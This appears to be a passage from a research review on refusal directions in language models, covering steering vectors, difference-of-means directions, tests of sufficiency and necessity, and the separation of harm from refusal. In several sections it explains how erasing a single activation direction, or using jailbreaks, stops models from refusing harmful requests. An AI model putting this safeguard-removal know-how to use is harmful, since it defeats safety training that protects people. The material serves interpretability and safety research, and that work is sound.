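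Changes in individual replies could have cancelled out in the average, and stronger steering might have had a visible effect. The researchers give an example at twice the strength, in which the model was asked for its favourite planet. It said that it had no personal preferences when the refusal vector was added, and named Earth when the vector was subtracted. This is only one harmless question, though, and the researchers limited the strength in their main tests because larger multipliers made the text worse.

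Part of the explanation may be that asking a model to answer with a letter changes how it handles refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B four-option questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both with the options and as ordinary questions without them. Llama refused many of the ordinary questions but almost never refused the lettered versions. It also picked the correct letter about as often on questions it usually refused without the options as on questions it never refused.

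The instruction to reply with a single letter was the main cause. Llama's refusals usually began with "I". On questions it usually refused, the probability that its reply would begin with "I" was about 0.5 when it saw the options without that instruction and about 0.05 when the instruction was added. Telling the model only that it was answering a multiple-choice question had much less effect.

The activations showed a similar difference. The researchers computed a refusal direction from prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, then measured the cosine similarity between that direction and each question's activation. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Llama, it was 0.11 to 0.12 for hazardous questions asked without lettered options, which the model usually refused, but only about 0.035 for the same questions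 with lettered options. That is close to the score for harmless questions, which was about 0.03.

The researchers also examined at which layers the answer emerged. The probability of refusing an ordinary question rose gradually from about layer 11. When the question was lettered, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, and a refusal never became likely. Switching off the ten attention components that contributed most to the letter raised the probability of the refusal's first word from under 0.01 to about 0.05. This suggests that choosing a letter partly blocks refusal, but most of the effect remained unexplained. In Qwen, the same intervention did not restore refusal, and the difference in cosine similarity was weak.

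If Llama 2 behaves like Llama 3.1, activations at an answer letter would contain little of the process that leads a model to begin a reply with "I cannot", and the average over 408 pairs would mostly capture the choice of one option over another. This is only an inference, because none of the options in the questions about hazardous knowledge was a refusal, while one always was in Panickssery's questions. However, the fine-tuning results are consistent with this inference, since training on the same letters also had little effect on written refusals. These results make it less likely that averaging was the main problem.

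Building the vector from full answers instead of letters seems to help a little. Im and Li replaced the letters with the full text of each option and recorded the activation at the end. In Llama 2 7B, the difference in written refusal scores between adding and subtracting this vector was 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.02 in the earlier study. Written refusal was still harder to change than corrigibility, for which the difference was 2.28 points.

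There is also evidence that vectors from lettered answers can work. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) compared them with their own method, which builds vectors from lists of related words. They chose 120 requests that Llama-3.1-8B should refuse but often didn't. Adding the vector from lettered answers raised the average refusal score from 0.46 to 1.36 on a scale from 0 to 2. It also raised the score on harmless requests from 0.08 to 0.58, so the model refused many things it should have answered. The vector from word lists did better on both, scoring 1.66 on the requests the model should refuse and 0.28 on the harmless ones.

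Raj's results were closer to the original ones. He had GPT-5.6 Sol rate written replies from his four models on a scale from 0 to 4, without telling it which replies came from a steered model. The average refusal score was 2.25 with the vector subtracted, 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with the vector added. Sycophancy again rose steadily, from 1.35 to 2.29 to 2.77. Raj used only 24 questions per behaviour, and limited the steering strength so that the models kept their scores on general knowledge tests. Weaker steering may partly explain why he found no increase in refusal where Wang and colleagues found a large one.

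These studies show that a vector built from lettered answers can change written refusals in some models and settings, but that its effect on lettered answers doesn't show whether it will do so. Many studies still use lettered questions because they are easy to score. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) justifies this by citing earlier findings that a model's lettered answers generally correlate with its written behaviour, but refusal in Llama 2 7B appears to be an exception.

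Avoiding lettered answers doesn't solve the whole problem. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) extracted vectors for writing styles in one setting and tested them in another, on summaries and emails. Some styles, such as the use of headers, became much weaker, while a tweet-like style became stronger. Hundia and colleagues built their vectors from complete replies by instructing the model to show a behaviour or its opposite. Their method for choosing a layer still worked, but a method for predicting which individual replies would respond to steering became unreliable, though it had worked for some behaviours with lettered answers. Researchers have to test a vector on ordinary replies to know how it affects them.

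### Steering and model size

Most of these experiments used small models. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied contrastive activation addition to the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter Llama 2 chat models, using lettered refusal questions. They found that the largest effect they could achieve was smaller in larger models, and suggested that the additional computation in a larger model weakens the vector's effect.

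They summarised the trend with the formula *y* = 0.081 + 2.4*e*^(−0.42*x*), where *y* is the peak effect and *x* is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so nearly all of the decline happens between the two smallest models. A formula with three adjustable numbers can closely fit three measurements whatever the underlying pattern, so the fit is weak evidence for a law. The steering may also have been weaker in the larger models, because the researchers did not scale the vector to the size of each model's activations, which Raj later did.

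Ali and colleagues also found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three model sizes. The earlier Llama 2 results show the same imbalance. In the 13B model, subtracting the vector lowered the refusal score by 0.22, while adding it raised the score by only 0.08. Ali and colleagues suggest that safety training had already moved the models close to maximum refusal, leaving little room for an increase. This explanation is plausible for lettered answers, where the 13B model started at 0.78 out of 1. It fits Raj's written replies less well, since their average score started at 2.62 out of 4 and still did not rise.

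## Evidence for a refusal direction

Vectors built from multiple-choice answers hardly changed how often Llama 2 7B refused requests in its written replies. Arditi and colleagues built vectors from prompt pairs instead, subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. These vectors had a far larger effect on ordinary written replies. In each of 13 chat models, they found a single direction that could make the model refuse harmless requests or stop it from refusing harmful ones. Most later work on refusal directions starts from this result.

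### Correlation, sufficiency and necessity

Suppose harmful requests have an average projection of 6 onto some direction and harmless requests an average of 1. The projection then predicts fairly well whether the model will refuse, but this is only a correlation. The harmful requests might also mention weapons more often, and a direction for weapons would show the same gap even if it did not affect the reply.

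To show that a direction mediates refusal, meaning that it is a causal link between request and reply, researchers have to change the model's activations. They test sufficiency by adding the direction while the model processes harmless requests. If the model now refuses, a high projection onto the direction is enough to cause refusal. They test necessity by erasing the direction, so that activations no longer differ along it. If the model stops refusing harmful requests, its ordinary refusals must have depended on the direction.

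A direction can pass the addition test and fail the erasure test, or the reverse. For example, suppose a direction represented only a system prompt's instruction to refuse everything. Adding it would cause refusals, but erasing it would leave ordinary safety refusals as they were, because models also refuse without such a prompt. Erasing a direction that a model needs to write coherent English would prevent refusals, because a model that produces gibberish can't refuse, but adding more of that direction wouldn't cause them. Researchers therefore also need to check that the model still works normally after they erase a direction.

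Correlations have already misled researchers in this area. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Researchers called some experts "safety experts" because they process tokens from harmful requests much more often than tokens from harmless ones. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) computed directions from the outputs of individual experts and found that the strength of an expert's association with harmful requests did not reliably predict whether its direction would change refusals.

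Even a successful intervention can be misleading. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied methods that shrink mixture-of-experts models by removing the experts that usage statistics mark as unimportant. The methods worked, but mainly because the early layers were so redundant that almost any way of choosing experts would have worked. A successful intervention on a refusal direction could be misleading in the same way if disturbing the activations in any direction had a similar effect.

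### The experiment on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues studied models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they computed candidate vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and used another 32 of each to choose one. They then tested that vector on 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions.

The test requests had to be new because good separation on the training instructions is weak evidence of a refusal direction. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate 256 points perfectly into two groups, even if the groups are random.

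In the sufficiency test, adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, as in the yoga example. Gemma's refusal there was fluent, stayed on the subject and gave a reason, though an absurd one. Damaged activations would be more likely to make a model ramble or repeat itself, so the vector seems to have triggered the process that normally produces refusals.

In the necessity test, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests once the researchers had erased the direction.

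Each model has its own refusal direction, because one model's activations don't correspond to another's. In all 13 models, though, a single direction out of thousands strongly influenced refusal. This held both for models that had learned to refuse from examples and for those trained by preference optimisation, so it doesn't seem to be peculiar to one developer's training.

### Counting refusals

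The researchers used two automatic measures. One searches each reply for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The other uses a language model to classify whether the reply contains harmful content. The table shows how five kinds of reply to a harmful request would ideally score.

| Reply to a harmful request | Refusal phrase found | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| An apology and nothing else | Yes | No |
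| A full answer | No | Yes |
| An apology followed by a full answer | Yes | Yes |
| A warning about the danger, in unusual words | No | No |
| Gibberish | No | No |

The phrase search counts gibberish as a successful removal of refusal, and the classifier corrects this. But the two measures together can't distinguish the last two rows, a refusal and a breakdown. The classifier also makes mistakes, for example when a reply sounds dangerous but contains nothing useful.

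The classifier can't identify refusals of harmless requests, because a refusal to discuss yoga and a list of its benefits are equally safe. The sufficiency test therefore depends on the phrase search, which can miss refusals and can also wrongly flag replies such as "I cannot recommend yoga highly enough". *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) describes similar problems with a stricter search that checks only how a reply begins. If an opening "I" counts as a refusal, the search wrongly flags "I can do that!" and misses "Here's why I cannot help". Such errors matter less when nearly every reply changes than when only a few do. They may matter more for newer models, which vary the wording of their refusals.

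Siu and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing directions from activations instead of replies. They looked for the direction that made the activations for harmless requests most resemble those for harmful ones, and vice versa. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as those chosen by searching replies for phrases. The original finding is therefore not an artefact of using a list of phrases to choose directions, though the researchers still had to judge written replies to measure the effect.

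Later studies mostly use a language model as the judge. Marbut and colleagues had GPT-4o sort replies into refusals, full responses and non-responses, which included gibberish. The judge agreed with human raters about whether the model had complied in 85% of a sample of 750 replies. That is accurate enough to detect a large effect, but a difference of a few percentage points between two directions could easily come from the judge's errors.

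### Comparison with random directions

Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, repeated the two tests on a small scale. Because earlier work had found that even a random vector can change a model's behaviour if it is long enough, Leung also ran every test with a random vector of the same length as the refusal vector, as a control. To meet the success criteria, which Leung set in advance, the refusal vector had to change the refusal rate by at least 50 percentage points from its starting level, and by at least 25 points more than the random vector did.

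The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and all the rates below come from requests that played no part in computing the direction.

| Refusal rate | No change | Refusal direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, direction erased | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless requests, direction added | 16% | 84% | 9% |

A second run with a new sample of instructions gave similar results. The model refused 12% of harmful requests with the refusal direction erased, and 94% of harmless requests with it added. The random direction again left refusal of harmful requests at 100%, so for this model at least, the size of the disturbance can't explain the effect.

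Leung had first tried Gemma 3 1B, which refused only about 40% of the harmful requests to begin with. The necessity test only works on models that refuse reliably, because otherwise there is little refusal to remove, and Leung had set a minimum refusal rate of 50%. The attempt is therefore not evidence for or against a refusal direction in Gemma 3 1B.

The results also depend on a crude phrase search and come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Leung therefore concludes only that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off in this model. This doesn't show that refusal is stored along a single direction, since other directions might also work.

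### Effects on other abilities

Arditi and colleagues tested whether erasing the direction had damaged the models generally, since such damage could also have explained the loss of refusals. Most scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed nearly the same, so the models could still understand and answer questions.

This is reassuring, but the tests consist mainly of harmless questions, and harmless requests have lower projections onto the refusal direction, so erasing it removes little from them. Siu and colleagues point out that harmless requests still have some component along the direction, which erasure also removes. Exam questions might not reveal what that component does.

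Erasing the direction did consistently lower scores on one test, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Arditi and his colleagues suggest that this is because many of the questions are close to subjects that models are trained to refuse. The test includes categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, so a change in refusal could plausibly change the answers.

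If this explanation is right, the fall should be concentrated in those categories and largely absent from questions about topics such as nutrition. A fall there too might be better explained by the direction having a broader role, such as making the model more cautious about doubtful claims. Either way, erasing the direction affects more than whether the model refuses or helps, even if the other effects are small.

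### Harm, danger or refusal

Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe the effect of changing the direction. They say the direction itself might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. Their two tests, adding the direction and erasing it, can't settle this. Suppose some layers of a model compute that a request for a forged passport is harmful, and later layers turn this into a refusal. Adding either a harm direction or a refusal direction would cause refusals, and erasing either would prevent them.

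The training data also can't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models tended to refuse. The difference of means therefore combines the differences between harmful and harmless requests with the differences between requests the model is about to refuse and those it is about to answer. The yoga reply fits a harm direction quite well, since Gemma described yoga as dangerous rather than merely declining. But this is weak evidence, because a model trained to explain its refusals might give such a reason whenever it refuses.

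Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) included requests that lacked necessary information, asked for something the model couldn't do, or treated the model as a human being. Erasing the direction computed from unsafe requests nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of these other requests. Erasing a direction for refusal in general should have reduced both kinds equally. The result suggests that prompt pairs based on harm give a direction at least partly specific to harm, and it leaves open how many directions refusal has.

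The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different collections, so the difference of means includes any consistent difference in topic and style. Reading activations at the marker tokens after the request may reduce the problem, since the model is about to generate its reply, but attention can still carry topic information to those tokens. The sufficiency test doesn't rule out such a mixture. If a vector is the sum of a part that causes refusal and a part that represents crime as a topic, adding the whole vector still causes refusals.

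Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, study what happens when such an accidental difference changes. In one of their tasks, harmful and harmless requests are either plain or wrapped in role-play or hypothetical stories. If most harmful requests in the training set are wrapped in stories and most harmless ones are plain, a direction for storytelling will separate the two groups well, but it will fail on a new set in which the harmless requests are the ones with stories.

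According to Karlekar and colleagues, a direction may also fail in a new setting because the model may represent harm differently in plain requests and in stories. Better matching can't fix this, so they compute one direction that all settings share and a correction for each setting. When the relation between style and harm changed, this method identified the concept more accurately than the plain difference of means. A direction computed from a single collection may thus describe that collection better than it describes the model.

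### Prompts that differ in one word

The most direct way to control for topic is to repeat the experiment with closely matched prompts. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, did this by adding one word to the end of each request. They used 24 word pairs, each with a word associated with harm and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden" or "illegal" and "compass". They combined every word pair with each of 96 requests to make 2,304 prompt pairs. The two prompts in each pair had the same original request and the same length, with the added word in the same position.

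For request *p* and word pair *w*, the difference *D* between the two activations can be split into four parts:

*D_pw* = μ + *A_p* + *B_w* + *I_pw*.

Here μ is the average difference over all the pairs, *A_p* is the part specific to the request, *B_w* is the part specific to the pair of words, and *I_pw* is the remainder. *A* and *B* each average to zero over the whole set, so averaging leaves only μ, the difference of means. In Qwen3.5-4B, just before the model replied, μ accounted for 30% of the total squared size of the differences, the request for 32%, the words for 15%, and the remainder for 23%.

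The average differences for most harm words pointed in similar directions. For 21 of the 24 word pairs, the average difference had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.96 with μ. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effect on refusal. When the researchers computed the direction from some requests and words and tested it on others, the harm word still raised the projection in 95% of cases.

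They then changed the activations in eight models, using each model's own direction:

- Adding the direction to requests without a harm word raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model.
- Subtracting it from requests with a harm word lowered the rate by 9 to 28 points, which reversed between 41% and 92% of the increase that the word had caused.
- Random directions of the same length, at right angles to the model's own, changed the rate by at most 2 points.

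The effects also grew with the strength of the change. A difference in topic between two sets of prompts can't explain these results, because there was only one set of requests. The effects are much smaller than Leung's, but topic may not explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues changed the activations much less extensively, and their vector represents the influence of one added word, whereas a harmful request differs from a harmless one throughout.

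Matching the requests does not settle whether the direction represents harm or refusal, however. The researchers chose the words for their association with harm and did not use refusals to compute the direction, so calling it a harm direction would be at least as justified. Adding "bomb" to a request can also change what the request appears to be about. In a related test with the words that shifted the activations most, the model treated the added word as part of what the user was asking for in 98.6% of its refusals.

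Two of their findings suggest that the direction is more than a record of harmful vocabulary. First, at the added word, the difference in activations was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal, but just before the reply, the part of the difference shared by all the pairs was larger than the part specific to the word. Second, the representation of a word outside any request had almost no positive correlation with how far that word would shift the activations along the direction. The model apparently computes the shift after reading the word, closer to the reply.

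The direction also predicted how new words would affect refusal. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each of 71,583 words shifted Qwen3.5-4B along it, then chose 40 words from across the range and added them to new requests that the model refused about half the time. The words' ranking by shift had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking by change in refusal. In the other seven models, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

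*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) reports the one contrary result: a direction computed from topic-matched prompts had almost no effect on refusal in Qwen 3.5 2B. Zhang and colleagues could both induce and suppress refusals in the same model, so matched prompts can give a working direction in it. The disagreement may come from how the prompts were matched. Harmless requests on the same subject as harmful ones still differ from them in many ways, while adding one word to a fixed request changes little else.

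### Tests on newer models

All of the original 13 models date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies have found refusal directions in several newer ones.

| Study | Newer chat models tested |
|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Later Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, 7 to 72 billion parameters |
| Marbut and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B, with the older Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE |
| Leung | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5 (0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Gemma-4-E2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini |

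GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is a useful addition because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different tokens through different experts. This could have prevented any single direction from having a consistent effect. Marbut and colleagues still found that subtracting one direction made all three of their models answer most harmful requests. A direction from a single expert also had a considerable effect, though usually a smaller one.

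The newest models in the table are small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters, and none of the studies tested a hosted model such as Claude or GPT-6. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to reconsider a request. Zhang and colleagues turned this reasoning off in the Qwen3.5 models, so their results apply to refusals that directly follow the request. A model that first reasons at length about whether to help might depend less on its activations right after the request.

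## What prompt pairs and response pairs each measure

Most of the refusal directions described so far come from prompt pairs, so they could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. A response pair avoids this problem by keeping the same harmless request and changing only the reply, though the two replies also tend to differ in tone, wording and length.

### Four combinations of request and reply

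A request can be harmful or harmless, and the model can refuse or answer it. The table shows which of the four combinations each contrast uses.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Prompt pairs | Neither |
| Harmless request | Response pairs | Prompt pairs and response pairs |

Prompt pairs compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers, so harmfulness and refusal change together. Response pairs compare refusals with answers to harmless requests, so only refusal changes. Neither type of pair includes harmful requests that the model answers.

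Suppose, for example, that harmfulness adds 3 to an activation's first coordinate and refusing adds 4 to its second. If answered harmless requests have the activation (0, 0), refused harmful ones have (3, 4) and refused harmless ones have (0, 4). Prompt pairs then give the vector (3, 4), and response pairs give (0, 4). Their cosine similarity is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8, so the vectors look similar even though the first partly represents harmfulness. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the harmfulness part, (3, 0), but this works because the example assumes that the effects of harmfulness and refusal add. A real model might represent refusing a harmful request quite differently from refusing a harmless one.

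With prompt pairs, researchers tend to read the activations after the request and before the model has written anything, while with response pairs they usually read them at the end of a finished reply. A vector from response pairs may therefore represent the fact that a text contains a refusal, rather than whatever led the model to refuse.

### One dimension for safety refusals

Wang, Miehling and colleagues compared prompt pairs and response pairs in October 2026, using 200 examples of each. They tested both kinds of pair on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the response pairs, they read the activations at the end of the reply.

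They also wanted to know how many directions it takes to control refusal. If refusal depends on several directions, adding or erasing all of them should work better than adding or erasing one. The researchers extracted subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions, each spanned by that many directions, from each set of activation differences. They used principal component analysis, singular value decomposition (which is similar but doesn't subtract the average first), and k-means clustering, which sorts the differences into *k* groups and uses the average of each group. With a single group, k-means gives the ordinary difference of means.

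The steerability score is the share of replies that change as intended and stay coherent. When directions are added, a reply to a harmless request counts if it is a coherent refusal. When directions are erased, a reply counts if it is coherent and does not refuse. For example, if erasure produced 30 coherent answers, 12 refusals and 8 incoherent replies, the score would be 30/50, or 60%.

Wang and colleagues call a behaviour *t*-dimensional if the scores for both adding and erasing rise with each new dimension up to *t* and then level off. They tested addition on 50 harmless requests and erasure on four sets of 50:

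- harmful requests on their own
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse anything harmful
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything

With the prompt contrast, a single direction was enough to control refusal in both models. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and erasing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Further dimensions brought little improvement. The original experiment on 13 models also found that one direction was enough. Several directions worked about equally well. All three extraction methods gave effective control in Qwen, and all but principal component analysis did in Llama.

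Even five dimensions from the response contrast did not give reliable control. In Llama, the score largely stopped improving after three dimensions, and erasing the subspace had little effect on any of the four sets. In Qwen, erasing it changed how often the model refused but also made many replies incoherent. Erasing the directions from prompt pairs did little to stop the models from refusing harmless requests when instructed to refuse.

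Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general has a richer geometry than safety refusal. Their results more firmly support the narrower conclusion that their response pairs missed the direction that controls Llama's refusals of plain harmful requests. Erasing the five-dimensional subspace found from response pairs failed to stop these refusals, but erasing a single direction found from prompt pairs succeeded, so the refusals can't be too complex for five dimensions to control. The response pairs could have missed this direction because the activations were read after the refusal was complete. The pairs also contained no instruction to refuse, whereas the test used such an instruction to make the model refuse harmless requests. A model may obey that instruction through much the same process it uses to obey an instruction to answer in French.

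Both models are small, and so are the test sets. With 50 requests, a true rate of 50% could easily be measured as anything from 36% to 64%. The researchers sampled three replies to each request, which narrows this range somewhat, but small differences between two and three dimensions could still be noise. The contrast between a direction that works and a subspace that doesn't is harder to explain as noise.

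Researchers can avoid reading finished replies by using harmless questions that the model sometimes refuses. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, did this with three models that process both images and text. They asked questions that could not be answered from the accompanying image, such as questions with a false premise, and sorted them by whether the model refused or attempted an answer. They computed the difference of means from activations read before the reply. This comparison stays within the bottom row of the table and contains no refusal text.

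Adding the resulting direction increased refusals, though by less than retraining did. It also increased refusals on prompts with different instructions, and the models did not start refusing to describe ordinary images. So contrasting refused and answered harmless requests can produce a direction that increases refusals. But the two groups contain different questions. Suresh and colleagues balanced them by category, which can't remove whatever made the model refuse some questions within a category and answer others.

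### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to study all four cases in the table, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They collected requests of each kind, including harmful ones that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the marker tokens between the request and the reply.

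At each token, the refused harmful requests and the answered harmless requests served as reference groups, and the experiment measured which group the remaining requests were closer to.

| Activation read at | Answered harmful requests are closer to | Refused harmless requests are closer to |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Just before the reply | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

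The activations therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the request, whether or not the model then refuses, and by refusal just before the reply. In the two-coordinate example, this is like seeing only the first coordinate at the earlier token and only the second at the later one.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the harmful and harmless groups at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. This confirms that causing refusals is not enough to show that a direction represents refusal.

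Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the grouping. The rows of the table depend on the researchers' view of what is harmful, and a model may classify requests differently. If it misclassifies a question about killing a Python process as harmful and refuses, the researchers will record a refused harmless request. The activations just before the reply could then still represent harmfulness as the model classifies it, and would match the refusals because the model refuses what it classifies as harmful.

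To rule this out, they needed a task in which judging a request harmful would not lead to a refusal. They described a request to the model and told it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model answers "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged. The model answers "Certainly" for a harmful request, and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this to "No".

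This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain why adding a direction that normally causes refusals should make a model say "Certainly". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is both the correct answer for a cake and a word that a refusal direction might favour anyway. Adding the refusal direction also produced "No" for harmful requests, where the correct answer was "Certainly". It seems more likely that the direction made a negative word more probable than that it made the model judge a dangerous request to be safe. This would hide any effect on the model's judgement. Neutral answers such as "red" and "blue" would make a better test.

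In a discussion of the work on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it, so the direction had arguably failed to cause a refusal. One of the researchers replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, which is to produce words that express refusal in the given context. The researcher left open whether models represent the general idea of declining or whether refusing is only producing those words.

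Harmful requests that the model answers provide further evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place. Training a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal. They used that signal to build a detector for harmful requests. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, the detector classified 75% correctly in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for this purpose. The detector could not have caught so many requests that the model failed to refuse if the activations represented only whether the model was about to refuse.

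However, the harmfulness direction also reflects accidental differences between requests. It is computed from the activation at the request's final token, which depends heavily on what that token is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the final token accounted for how far requests lay along such a direction. If harmful requests in a collection tend to end with a full stop and harmless ones with a question mark, the direction may partly reflect punctuation.

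Another way to separate harm from refusal is to use a model that has not yet had safety training. Such a model has not learned to refuse, so a comparison of harmful and harmless requests stays in the right-hand column of the table. A LessWrong post, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, traces such directions through the training of an open model. Directions from late pretraining, before any chat training, had a modest effect on the finished chat model, while those from later stages of training steered it much more effectively. The additive picture predicts this difference, since (3, 0) contains only harm and (3, 4) also contains refusal. However, directions from later stages may also work better simply because the model has changed less since then.

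In the original experiment with prompt pairs, Arditi and colleagues read activations at the marker tokens after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. The direction from Arditi's experiment may therefore represent refusal more than harm. But it can't represent every kind of refusal equally, because erasing a similar direction left many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests in place and did little against refusals the model had been instructed to give. A direction for refusing on safety grounds would fit both findings.

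### Refusing for lack of knowledge

If a direction is specific to safety refusals, other kinds of refusal should have their own directions. The best-studied of these other kinds is abstention, in which a model declines because it can't answer reliably. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues compared abstention with safety refusal using matched sets of four requests. Each set contains a request the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each.

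All four prompts share a topic and wording, such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" In the knowledge version, the target is invented or otherwise unverifiable, while in the safety version it is real but sensitive. The targets in a set might be a fictional company, a private individual, and two organisations that publish their numbers.

The researchers started with 600 pairs of requests that models should refuse, written by a language model from templates. Fixed rules removed 125 pairs and a judge model removed another 91, leaving 384. Of these, 269 had acceptable answerable versions of both requests, making complete sets of four. The researchers kept the 213 sets on which all six of their models refused both requests they should refuse and answered the other two. The models were chat versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a copy of each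 that the researchers had trained further to refuse for both reasons.

For each reason, they computed the difference of means between the refused requests and their answerable versions. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. Each direction mixes refusal with its cause, but the causes differ, so what the directions share is a reasonable candidate for refusal itself. Suppose that each direction is the sum of a shared refusal component of length *r* and its own cause component of length *s*, and that all three components are at right angles. The cosine similarity is then *r*² / (*r*² + *s*²), so a value of 0.75 would mean that refusal accounts for three quarters of each direction's squared length.

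The researchers also report that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between the two. This projection always equals √((1 + *c*) / 2), where *c* is the cosine similarity between the two directions, so the higher numbers are not evidence of closer agreement.

Probes transferred better from safety requests to knowledge requests than the other way around. A probe trained to separate refused safety requests from their answerable versions also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge requests correctly. A probe trained on the knowledge requests classified only 58% to 63% of the safety requests correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues think that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. The knowledge probe may instead have learned an easier cue, such as an invented name, that is absent from the safety requests. That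 would fit with its higher accuracy on its own kind of request, about 95% compared with 82% to 86% for the safety probe.

The differences between the two directions became prominent only in the last layers. There, the researchers identified the words that the directions made more likely. The shared direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". From this, the researchers suggested that a model first commits to refusing and then settles on a reason.

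Steering gave some support to this idea. Adding either the knowledge or the safety direction generally made models refuse answerable requests, strongly in the retrained Llama and less so in the retrained Gemma. When the researchers added only the part specific to one reason, the stated reason changed to missing information for the knowledge part and safety concerns for the safety part. They illustrate this with replies to one matched pair of requests, so it is unclear how consistently it happens.

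### Much weaker overlap in another matched test

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also used matched requests but found far less overlap. They studied three reasons for declining: an ambiguous question, a lack of knowledge and a conflict with human values. Within each pair, they changed only a phrase or two. For instance, they made a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale* ambiguous by removing the year, because several films share that title. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between the knowledge and safety directions, 0.16 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety.

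Differences between the two studies' pairs may explain much of the gap. Son and colleagues matched the knowledge and safety requests to each other as well as to their answerable versions. Itai and colleagues took knowledge questions from a trivia collection and safety requests from a list of harmful instructions, so their two directions come from requests about different subjects. Son and colleagues also kept only requests that every model handled as intended, while Itai and colleagues sorted theirs by whether the model *should* decline. Qwen refused all the harmful test requests but sometimes answered the ambiguous and unanswerable ones, and every such answer weakens the refusal component in the average. The choice of layer may explain part of the remaining gap, because Son and colleagues chose the layer with the closest agreement, and Itai and colleagues compared directions from the layers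 where steering worked best.

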